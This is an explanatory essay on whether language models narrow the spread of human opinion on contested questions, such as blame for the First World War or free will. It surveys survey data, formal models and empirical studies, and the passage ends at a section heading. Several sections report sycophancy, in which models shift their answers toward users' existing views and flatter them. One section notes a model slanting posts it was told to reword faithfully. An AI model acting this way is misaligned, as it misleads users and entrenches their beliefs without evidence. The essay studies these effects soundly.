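# Do language models homogenise human views on contested historical and philosophical questions?

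## What would count as homogenising people's views?

Homogenising people's views means reducing the spread of opinion across a population, whichever way the average view moves. People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions they once took to a teacher, an encyclopedia or a search engine. Some of these questions have no agreed answer, such as whether morality is objective or which country was to blame for a war. A few companies supply most of the models, and one model can answer the same question for millions of people, so researchers have begun to ask whether opinion on contested questions will become more uniform. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn of a loss of variety in language, perspective and reasoning.

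### Disagreement among people who know the subject

Philosophers have unusually good records of their own disagreements. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the organisers emailed 7,685 academic philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed the questionnaire. About four-fifths of those emailed held regular posts in six mainly English-speaking countries, and the rest worked elsewhere but published in English. The results therefore describe English-language academic philosophy, with a bias towards its analytic tradition. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, endorse several views, write in their own, or say they did not know the issue well enough. The percentages that follow combine accepting with leaning, and exclude anyone who skipped the question or was unfamiliar with it.

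On free will, 59% favoured compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Another 19% chose libertarianism, the view that people act freely and determinism is false, while 11% denied free will and 11% gave other answers. On what makes actions right, 37% favoured virtue ethics (good character), 32% deontology (duties) and 31% consequentialism (outcomes), while 18% gave other answers. The ethics figures add up to more than 100% because some people endorsed more than one theory.

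The third question, Newcomb's problem, is a puzzle about rational choice. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The first visibly holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. About 39% of respondents would take both boxes, since the money is already in place and taking both always adds $1,000. Another 31% would take only the second box, since people who do so tend to leave with $1 million. The remaining 30% gave some other response. These figures come from only about 1,070 respondents, as many skipped the puzzle or did not know it.

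A spread of views can be healthy even when one view has a majority. Compatibilism has a clear majority, for example, but the rival views still have serious defenders. The spread can also differ between specialists and everyone else. Of those who took a side on God's existence, 78% of philosophers of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other respondents, though the survey doesn't show whether study changed their minds or belief drew them to the subject.

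Historians can agree on facts and still draw different conclusions from them, as they do about responsibility for the First World War. In the BBC's *World War One*, a 2014 magazine feature, ten historians each named the state or states they held responsible. Four named Austria-Hungary and Germany together, two named Germany alone, and two divided the blame among six states. One named Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia, and one gave Serbia the largest share. An editor chose the ten, so they are not a representative sample of the profession, and their reasoning is more informative than the count. Most cite the "blank cheque", Germany's promise in July 1914 to support Austria-Hungary unconditionally against Serbia. Max Hastings concludes that Germany alone could have halted the slide to war at any time. Sean McMeekin agrees that there would have been no war without the blank cheque, but still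 places much of the blame on Russia, which mobilised first.

### Which questions are contested

That pattern gives a definition. A question is contested if informed people still disagree on it after considering the same evidence. The causes of the First World War pass this test. Whether the Holocaust happened does not, although some people deny it. If the mere existence of dissenters were enough, a handful of deniers could make any fact contested. Denial survives only by discarding the evidence that the definition requires people to consider. (Historians do argue about how and when the Nazi leadership settled on genocide, and a question of that kind can be contested.)

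Philosophers of education have drawn much the same line, because teachers need to know when to stay neutral. Under the epistemic criterion, as Warnick and Smith summarise it, a matter is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. On everything else, the teacher may endorse the correct answer. Warnick and Smith object that the criterion's supporters overlook how many dimensions the issue has. Michael Hand, its best-known defender, answers a range of critics in *Revisited* (2025). The debate continues, and any version of the line requires someone to judge who counts as informed. Many cases will be harder to classify than the two above.

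### Measuring spread

Suppose five people rate Germany's responsibility for the war from 0 (none) to 10 (all of it), and answer 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5, and so is the median, the middle answer when they are put in order. Spread is how far the answers differ from one another. The standard measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The distances here are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the variance is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 5 = 8. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.8 points on the scale.

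Now let the five people change their minds in different ways.

| Change | Answers afterwards | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Persuasion alone | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Homogenisation alone | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Persuasion and homogenisation | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Polarisation | 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 | 5 | 4.0 |

Persuasion can shift a population's average view a long way without reducing disagreement. In May 1945, a French pollster asked which country had done most to defeat the Nazis, and 57% of respondents said the Soviet Union, 20% the United States and 12% the United Kingdom. By 2024, according to YouGov's *Did the US, Soviet Union, or United Kingdom make the greatest contribution?*, the French figures were 17%, 47% and 10%. Variance can't measure disagreement here because countries do not lie on a scale, but we can use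 the chance that two randomly chosen respondents disagree. Among people who chose one of the three countries, that chance was 52% in 1945 and 53% in 2024, even though the most common answer had changed from the Soviet Union to the United States.

Whether views have homogenised also depends on whose opinions are counted. In 2025 YouGov found that 41% of Britons gave the United Kingdom the most credit, compared with 5–11% of people in the United States and the four other European countries polled. If some of those Britons switched to crediting the United States, a common answer elsewhere, opinion across the six countries could become more uniform while opinion within Britain became, for a time, more divided.

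Polarisation is harder to distinguish from homogenisation, partly because the word has so many uses. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine in *Understanding Polarization*. They use "spread" for the gap between the two most extreme opinions and "dispersion" for measures such as the standard deviation. "Spread" here means what they call dispersion. Another of their measures, coverage, is how much of the range of possible opinion anyone occupies. It can reveal losses that the standard deviation misses. If the one historian in the BBC's group who chiefly blamed Serbia joined the largest camp, the number of positions would drop from five to four, and nobody in the group would argue that Serbia was chiefly to blame.

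Camps can move further apart even as the views of the whole population become more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to move its answer toward what the user already thinks. The experimenters measured whether conversations with an AI widened the gap between people who first leaned high and people who first leaned low. They note that when initial leanings are lopsided, this gap can grow while overall polarisation shrinks, or the reverse. For example, if one person answers 4 and four others answer 6, 6, 10 and 10, the gap between the two camps' averages is 4 points and the standard deviation is 2.4. If the four then settle on 8 and the first person moves to 3, the gap grows to 5 points but the standard deviation falls to 2.

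### Similar words, and agreement with good reasons

People can use the same phrases to defend opposite conclusions, so similar wording is weak evidence of similar views. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) tests this distinction on computer code, where wording is easier to separate from substance than in prose. It covers 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT appeared, contestants' code grew more alike in surface features, such as variable names and routines for loading data. By May 2026, 92% of submissions that set a random seed (an arbitrary number that makes results repeatable) used 42, a number famous from a Douglas Adams novel. The trend in how similar their underlying approaches were did not change significantly, although contests with more signs of AI use had slightly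 more similar approaches on one of two measures.

Burtch's explanation is that people make the choices they care about themselves and delegate the rest, as when a contestant specifies the algorithm and lets the assistant pick the seed. That is a plausible reading of the code, but it offers little reassurance about contested questions, because someone who asks a chatbot who caused the First World War may have delegated the opinion itself.

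Opinion may also narrow because the evidence has improved. After the Second World War, the comfortable view was that the great powers shared responsibility for the First. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer used previously unknown documents to argue that Germany had started it. According to the Open University, many of his ideas gained acceptance after a furious public campaign to discredit him. The shift was only partial. Gerhard Hirschfeld, one of the BBC's ten, reports that most historians now find Fischer's focus on German war aims far too narrow, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* calls each consensus of the past century fragile and short-lived.

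A smaller standard deviation shows that views have converged, but not whether people were persuaded by evidence, such as Fritz Fischer's on the origins of the First World War, or followed a fashion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agreement among epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge, can be a reason for more confidence in a belief. This reason is strongest when the peers have judged separately. If five people repeat the same paragraph from the same chatbot, their agreement is little more evidence than the paragraph alone.

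### Why many users may get similar answers

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Sourati and colleagues argue that this objective itself favours common continuations over rare ones. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant with preferred ways of answering. They typically fine-tune it on sample requests with good replies, then on pairs of replies in which one is ranked above the other, and finally reward it for outputs that pass some test.

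When a user asks a question, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software draws one token after another, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draws follow the probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, they turn up at those rates. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%, so the most likely token comes up more often even though the model hasn't changed.

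Training also narrows the range of a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with copies released from each stage of training. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. The average fell from 0.32 before post-training to 0.11 and 0.12 in the two finished assistants they followed. Vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied, so the answers said much the same thing in different words. But on prompts about values, one of the two assistants still gave answers that contradicted one another, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of stances or incoherence.

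The preference for certain answers may begin in pre-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a model fresh from pre-training and fine-tuned it on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for metaphors about time, 48% of the model's answers compared it to a river. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training examples included five to seven copies of it. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals and strengthens preferences formed in pre-training, whereas Karouzos and colleagues attribute more of the narrowing to the data that developers use in post-training. Metaphors are not opinions about history, but both teams find this narrowing in the assistants that people use.

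Most users see a model's default answer, the one it gives when nobody has asked for a particular slant or persona. Users can get a different answer through persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a described person would. Most people with a quick question about 1914 presumably do not do this.

### Three links

Models homogenise opinion only if they give similar answers to different people, those people adopt some of what they read, and the spread of opinion in the population then falls. Each condition needs its own evidence, since showing that models give similar answers, for example, does not show that people adopt them.

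Much of the best-known work studies only the models. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results formed two main clusters. The paper suggests only that such sameness "may" spread to human expression. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) questions even the evidence about models, objecting that nobody had given the same task to a matched group of people, who might also have often compared time to a river. Research on epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world that a source gives across many answers, also concerns models' output. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* defines the term a little more widely, to include explanations and routes of reasoning, but this still measures what a model makes available to users.

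Users phrase their requests differently, argue back, and forget most of what they read. Evidence on whether they adopt a model's views therefore has to come from their own answers before and after they use the model.

Adoption does not guarantee the third link either. If ten people all answer 2 on the scale of German responsibility, a chatbot tells each of them 8, and half adopt that answer, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 3, even though the chatbot gave everyone the same answer. Opinion can also narrow for other reasons, such as a new school curriculum or a newly opened archive, so a fall in spread among chatbot users is weak evidence that chatbots caused it without a comparison group of similar people who did not use one.

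## How could a shared source of answers shrink the spread of opinion?

Most people who consult a chatbot presumably move part of the way towards its answer and don't adopt it outright. If everyone moves towards the same point, they end up closer together. Suppose a person with view x reads a model's answer m and gives it a weight w, where 0 means ignoring the answer and 1 means adopting it. The new view is

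(1 − w)x + wm.

Suppose two people place German responsibility for the First World War at 3 and 9 on the 0–10 scale. Both read an answer of 6 and give it a weight, w, of 0.2, so they move a fifth of the way towards it, to 3.6 and 8.4. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. If everyone in the population reads the same answer and gives it the same weight, every gap shrinks by a fifth. A standard deviation of 2 then falls to 1.6, and the variance is multiplied by (1 − w)², falling from 4 to 2.56.

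The spread in that formula does not depend on the model's answer. An answer of 10 shifts the average more than an answer of 5 does, but both reduce the spread by the same amount. A balanced answer can therefore homogenise opinion as much as a slanted one.

Repetition matters more, provided that people keep each change in their views. Five consultations then reduce the standard deviation of opinion from 2 to about 0.7. If people drift back to their original views in between, the standard deviation is 1.6 after each consultation, however often they ask.

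*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives some idea of how large w can be. In its experiment, 69 participants made forecasts and then revised them after seeing advice. The fitted weight was 0.65 for a company's AI system and 0.55 for a personal one. By a second measure, people moved 41% of the way towards the personal AI's advice and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. People probably hold their moral and historical views more tightly than their forecasts, which have right answers. But an AI that is no more persuasive than a human expert can still homogenise opinion if it gives millions of people the same advice.

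### Answers that lean towards the user

A sycophantic model does not give everyone the same answer. Suppose it moves a fraction s of the way from its default answer m towards the user's view, so that the user reads m + s(x − m). Putting this in place of m in the first formula gives a new view of

(1 − w(1 − s))x + w(1 − s)m,

and the variance falls to (1 − w(1 − s))² of its old value. With w at 0.2 and s at 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.8 instead of 1.6. At s = 1 the model repeats the user's view and the spread stays where it was. Above 1 the model overshoots. If its default is 6 and s is 1.5, a user at 8 reads an answer of 9 and moves up to 8.2, and the spread grows.

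The value of s for real models is uncertain but probably above 0. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the standard model was more likely to agree than disagree with participants in all 30 tasks, and more likely to flatter than criticise them. Those ratings don't measure how far the answers moved.

Sycophancy can also change how firmly people hold their views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an ideally rational user who tells a chatbot what they believe and asks for evidence. The chatbot picks examples that fit the belief. The user takes them for a fair sample and, even with no bias of their own, grows more confident despite having learned nothing about the world. Among such users, the standard deviation of opinion would not change, but everyone would be harder to persuade.

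### When only some people use the model

If a random share p of the population uses the model and the rest do not, the variance becomes

p(1 − w)²σ² + (1 − p)σ² + p(1 − p)w²(m − μ)²,

where σ is the original standard deviation and μ the original mean. The first term is the reduced spread among users, and the second is the unchanged spread among everyone else. The third is new disagreement between the two groups, which appears because the model has pulled its users away from the old average.

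Suppose a fifth of people use the model (p = 0.2), each user moves halfway towards its answer (w = 0.5), opinions start with a standard deviation of 2 (σ = 2), and the model's answer lies 4 points from the mean. The three terms are then 0.2, 3.2 and 0.64, so the variance rises from 4 to 4.04. It falls to 3.5 when half the population uses the model and to 1 when everyone does. With these values, the variance is above its starting level only while fewer than a quarter of people use the model. A survey early in the spread of chatbots could therefore find no narrowing, or a slight widening, and a later one could find a sharp fall. The early rise does not occur if the model's answer matches the existing average, because the third term is then zero.

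Whenever people trust the model to different degrees, those who trust it most move furthest towards its answers. This creates differences between people that partly offset the narrowing of opinion. Partial uptake is an extreme case, in which some people don't use the model at all.

### Several models, several camps

Competing models may disagree, and one model may answer differently from one conversation to the next. Suppose everyone consults a model, chance decides which answer each person gets, and those answers have a standard deviation of τ. The new variance of opinion is (1 − w)²σ² + w²τ². If people's views start with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 and they give the model's answer a weight (w) of 0.5, a single fixed answer reduces the standard deviation to 1. Answers that vary as much as people's views do (τ = 2) reduce it to 1.4. Opinion still narrows in the second case because each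 person averages their own view with an unrelated one. To prevent any narrowing at w = 0.5, the answers would have to vary 1.7 times as much as people's views. At w = 0.2 they would have to vary three times as much, but that requires a τ of 6, and no standard deviation on a 0–10 scale can exceed 5.

However, people do not choose their models by chance. If two equal camps have average opinions of 3 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total variance is 5, with 1 from differences within the camps and 4 from the difference between them. If everyone gives a weight of 0.5 to one model whose answer is 5, the camps' averages move to 4 and 6. The variance within each camp falls to 0.25, and the total falls to 1.25. If each camp instead gives that weight to its own model, with answers of 1 and 9, the averages move to 2 and 8. The variance within each camp still falls to 0.25, so people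 agree more with their own side, but the total rises to 9.25, so the population as a whole is more divided.

*Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that rewords the messages people send one another. If two groups receive the same mixture of reworded messages, the rewording cannot by itself make their inputs differ, but it can if it depends on who receives the message.

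### When opinion feeds back into the model

So far we have treated the model's default answer as fixed. But developers retrain models on new text, and people write some of that text after consulting a model. Several theorists have asked where this loop leads.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start from a classic model of social learning in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of their contacts' beliefs. They add an AI that averages the population's beliefs and feeds the result back to everyone. Beliefs converge on a single value. They would also converge without the AI, provided that everyone can influence everyone else at least indirectly, but the AI changes the value they converge on. If the AI updates quickly, almost no way of weighting its training data reliably brings the consensus closer to the average of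 what people originally knew. This becomes possible if the AI updates more slowly or if separate AIs handle separate topics.

In other models, people hold on to their starting views to some extent. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first had nine language models improve or draft social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. One of them, Gemma 3, shifted posts in favour of every topic except atheism. The researchers then simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users. At each step, every user averaged their original opinion with what their contacts appeared to think after the AI's edits. When 60% of users relied on the AI, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the slant introduced by a single round of editing. Despite this large effect on the average, disagreement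 survives because each person's opinion always includes part of their original one.

Whether everyone ends up with the same opinion therefore depends heavily on an assumption about people that has little to do with AI. Real people seem closer to those in the second kind of model, since centuries of argument about free will have not produced a consensus.

#### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024; published in *AI & Society* in 2025) models the range of information in circulation. Knowledge collapse is a lasting narrowing of the information people come across, caused by reliance on sources that favour common claims. Peterson's simulation represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails.

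1. In each round, 25 people choose between researching the full curve, asking a cheaper AI, and doing nothing. The AI supplies only ideas from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
2. The 100 most recent findings make up public knowledge.
3. People earn more when their finding brings public knowledge closer to the full curve. Rare ideas therefore become more valuable as they grow scarce, and people gradually learn this from past rewards.
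4. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes existing public knowledge to be all there is.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the full curve, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they do not overlap. The final distance is 0.09 when the AI costs as much as full research, 0.22 when it is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it is half the price. (Peterson calls the last figure 3.2 times the first, but the rounded figures give more than four times.) The loss is smaller when people learn quickly that rare ideas are valuable, and minimal when the AI omits only ideas more than two standard deviations from the average. Without new generations, people still lose some of the tails, but the loss does not grow over time.

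The simulation assumes that the AI is narrow and tests whether self-interest would lead people to correct for it. On contested questions that correction is probably weaker than in Peterson's model, because nobody can check whether an unusual reading of 1914 has brought the public closer to the truth. In simulations by Collins and colleagues, which *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises, people could escape a known trap, in which easy copying fails to make the population better off, if they relearned a matter for themselves after a copied answer had failed. But a copied opinion about the war seldom fails in a way its owner would notice.

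A narrower range of information doesn't necessarily produce a narrower range of opinion. Two people who know only the five most common arguments about free will can still disagree about which is best. Peterson's model is most relevant to coverage, the range of positions that anyone holds, because nobody can adopt a view they have never encountered.

Knowledge could also shrink even if AI had no bias towards common ideas. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who study a problem also add to a shared stock of general knowledge as a by-product. In the model, AI weakens their reason to study, and the stock can gradually disappear.

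#### One model or many

If relying on one narrow source is the danger, using several might help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested this on language models themselves. The researchers divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own portion. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided as training data for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models could still predict the original human writing.

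A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but its performance fell quickly as it retrained on its own output. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. A group of sixteen began badly but improved, and it did best in a larger version of the experiment. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with human writing in each round helped the single model most but barely changed the pattern.

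These models had between 124 million and 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and commercial models are far larger. The researchers also made the copies differ by giving them separate data. Competing chatbots are trained on much of the same internet text, so the number of companies may overstate the number of independent sources. The experiment had no human participants, so although it shows that variety among models can preserve what they have learned about human writing, it doesn't show whether their users' opinions would stay varied.

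#### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and language models will reinforce one another's beliefs until a population settles on false ones that new evidence can hardly shift. In the paper's mathematical model, everyone estimates the same unknown quantity and makes a new, imperfect observation of it in each round. They tell an AI their current beliefs, and the AI combines these and broadcasts the result. Each person treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier belief. They therefore count that belief twice, report the result to the AI, and count it again in the next round.

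In Qiu and colleagues' model, a population is certain to become confident of something false if people and the AI trust each other's beliefs enough. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the trust the AI places in each person's belief, and λ₂ the trust each person places in the AI, where 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. The false confidence is certain when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. With 100 users, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough. Qiu and colleagues concede that people may put less trust in any one belief as the group grows, and that fact-checking works against false confidence.

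Below the threshold, everyone also converges, but on the truth. The threshold therefore determines whether the consensus is true or false, not whether disagreement survives. It also depends on there being a fact that people can keep observing, and there may be none for a question such as whether morality is objective.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations from a site that gave access to ChatGPT. Over a year, the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages became less varied in conversations with GPT-4 and more varied in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three model version changes they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. They call this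 early-stage evidence. It also concerns the subjects people raise, which can become less varied even if opinions on those subjects do not.

### Simulated discussion groups

Researchers have also used language models instead of equations to simulate people. Qiu and colleagues assigned opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum to 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano. In each round the copies consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had summarised all their opinions. On every topic the copies' opinions ended up clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic the average rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9.

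*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) offers an explanation for how a group of simulated people could reach one end of an opinion scale, wherever it started. If each exchange nudges the group's average slightly in the same direction, the nudges add up. Simple averaging could not produce this result, because it would leave a group with balanced views near the middle. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found, over 764 experiments, that the final consensus depended little on the starting opinions. It seemed to depend on the topic and the model's biases.

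Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated those biases from the effects of discussion. They paired copies of six models to discuss 12 questions, including whether humans have free will. Most pairs moved towards a position specific to the question, usually after a single exchange, and that position largely matched what the model said when asked alone. For most models, this tendency was stronger than the other speaker's influence. Pairs of Grok 4.1 were the exception and stayed about as far apart as they began.

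Simulations can still give researchers ideas to test on people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 discussions of 50 controversial statements, with and without an AI adviser. An adviser told to be neutral changed the average rating by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in groups of similar people, and by 0.07 in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded groups drift towards extremes and the adviser pulls them back. If that held for real groups, a neutral chatbot would reduce the spread between groups in particular. However, the shifts are small, and language models played all the participants.

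Simulated people are not evidence about real ones, and they tend to converge too much, which is the effect in question here. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 controversial topics in groups of four. They then had seven language models play the same participants, using each person's background and initial opinion. The simulated groups converged more strongly than the human ones. Further training on the human conversations reduced this gap, but the simulated participants still changed their minds differently from the real ones. Convergence in a simulation may therefore reflect only the tendencies of the model playing the participants.

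### When each model predicts convergence

The table lists the conditions for each outcome. K stands for σ²(2 − w)/w, the point at which new disagreement exactly offsets the narrowing. It equals 3σ² when w is 0.5 and 9σ² when w is 0.2, so people who give a model little weight are also unlikely to end up more divided because of it. The first row includes a new case, in which people recoil from a model's answer, so w is negative and they move apart. Rows two to four assume that w is between 0 and 1.

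| Model | Spread falls | Spread stays the same | Spread grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads one answer | w is above 0, up to 1 | w = 0 | w is below 0 |
| The answer leans towards the user | s is below 1 | s = 1 | s is above 1 |
| Only a share p of people use the model | (1 − p)(m − μ)² is below K | It equals K | It is above K |
| Chance decides which answer each person gets | τ² is below K | It equals K | It is above K |
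| Repeated averaging (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Always, with or without AI | Never | Never |
| Knowledge collapse (Peterson), for the range of information | AI is cheap and omits much, and new generations take what remains for the whole | Roughly, if AI is no cheaper than full research or omits only very rare ideas | Not modelled |
| Lock-in (Qiu and colleagues) | Always: on the truth if trust is low, on a falsehood if it is high | Never | Never |

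## Do models give a narrower range of answers than other sources?

Opinion narrows more if everyone who asks about 1914 reads the same answer than if the answers vary. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure how much models' answers vary. Every model tested gave a narrower range of claims than a basic web search, although the gap has shrunk over time.

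The researchers tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), released between late 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics included 30 general ones, such as democracy and colonialism, and 125 people and events from 12 countries, such as the Dreyfus affair, the Falklands War and the Partition of India. They put each topic into 200 prompts modelled on what real users ask for, such as an essay about the topic. This produced 1.7 million responses, from which they calculated a measure of variety in three steps.

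1. A language model split each response into separate claims about the topic, 70 million in all.
2. Software grouped claims with the same meaning, which it took to be claims that each imply the other. The statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not share almost all their words, but they belong in different groups.
3. The researchers calculated the effective number of groups, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. A source that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one of the four takes up 85% of its output and the others 5% each, it scores only 1.8.

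Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so the team also trimmed the samples until each covered a similar estimated share of the claims its source would eventually produce. The grouping was good, but in a check, about 14% of leftover claims belonged in an existing group. These errors make every source look somewhat more varied than it is.

### Models against a web search

For comparison, the researchers took up to 40 top Google results for each topic. The search results averaged 3,110 effectively different claims per topic, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the work, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), instead describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied. The real gap is probably larger, because the search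 results covered a smaller share of what is on the web than the models' responses covered of what the models could produce.

Most models did much worse than GPT-5. The average was about 940 for models answering from memory and about 1,600 with retrieval-augmented generation, in which they also received passages from the search results. Larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same material, but they did not test this.

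The variety of answers increased from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, released a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile with a steady collapse in variety. Models newer than GPT-5 may already give answers as varied as those from a search.

The comparison may also be unfair, because one model wrote all 200 answers, while forty web pages may have forty authors. A historian who wrote 200 essays about the Dreyfus affair would repeat themselves too. The result shows that people could see a narrower range of answers if they replaced many sources with one model, but not that a model is more repetitive than a person.

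Retrieval helped most with general topics and with the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers searched from the United States, and the gains were larger for countries with more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73).

For eight countries, the researchers also compared what models wrote from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the models reproduced a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local-language ones. The reverse was not true for any country. Someone who asks in English about another country's history is therefore more likely to read the version told in English. All the prompts were in English, and models can answer differently in another language.

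### Different models, similar answers

Consulting a second chatbot helps only if its answers differ from the first one's. *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the time metaphors described earlier, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For 100 of these requests, the researchers collected 50 answers from each of 25 models. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar each pair was. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

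Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and self-help. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average.

However, two answers to the same request will share a subject, and often a length and tone, even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested how much this affects similarity scores, using answers from 43 of the original models. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored above 0.8, depending on how the critics identified the ideas. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat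 themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest. The original paper's choice of time as an example also favoured its case, because answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried.

Embedding similarity is a particularly poor measure of agreement on contested questions. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between the two opposite statements about Shannon, so two answers about who caused a war could score 0.94 whether they agree or contradict each other. When the researchers applied the *Artificial Hivemind* method to their own data, the differences due to model size and retrieval disappeared.

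### A human comparison on contested questions

The critics of *Artificial Hivemind* tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, avoided much of this problem by using older essays from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ran until 2018. In each debate, several invited writers answered the same question in short essays. The researchers took 1,039 essays from 195 debates and had models from five companies answer the same questions.

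Another language model identified the main argument of each essay and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. Its judgements matched those of each of two human annotators on 93% of a sample. About 65% of the human arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced essays in favour of sensible hygiene without total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, and others wrote about advertising, religious purification or differences between cultures.

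Two features of the design exaggerate the contrast. Editors who commission a debate presumably look for people who disagree, so the writers were probably more varied than nine people chosen at random. The researchers also reduced each model's answers to one representative argument, which hides any variety among them. The 3.4% therefore measures how often one company's typical argument differed from the others'.

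The same pattern appeared in longer essays from the *Boston Review*, where 79% of human arguments and 18% of the models' were unique. It also held in six recent forums, some of which postdated the models' training data, so the models were not simply reproducing memorised debates. Even when people and models made the same main argument, 41% of the people's supporting points were unique, against 9% of the models'. This evidence that models narrow the range of views on offer is stronger than the evidence from the time metaphors, because it concerns contested questions and compares models with people.

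### Why the answers are alike

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term *generative monoculture* for model output that is less varied than the source data for the same task. The paper reported the effect in both prose and code, although the researchers could not examine the models' full training data. A model's output can be less varied than its sources without resembling other models' output, so low variety within one model and similarity between models may have different causes.

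#### Overlapping training text

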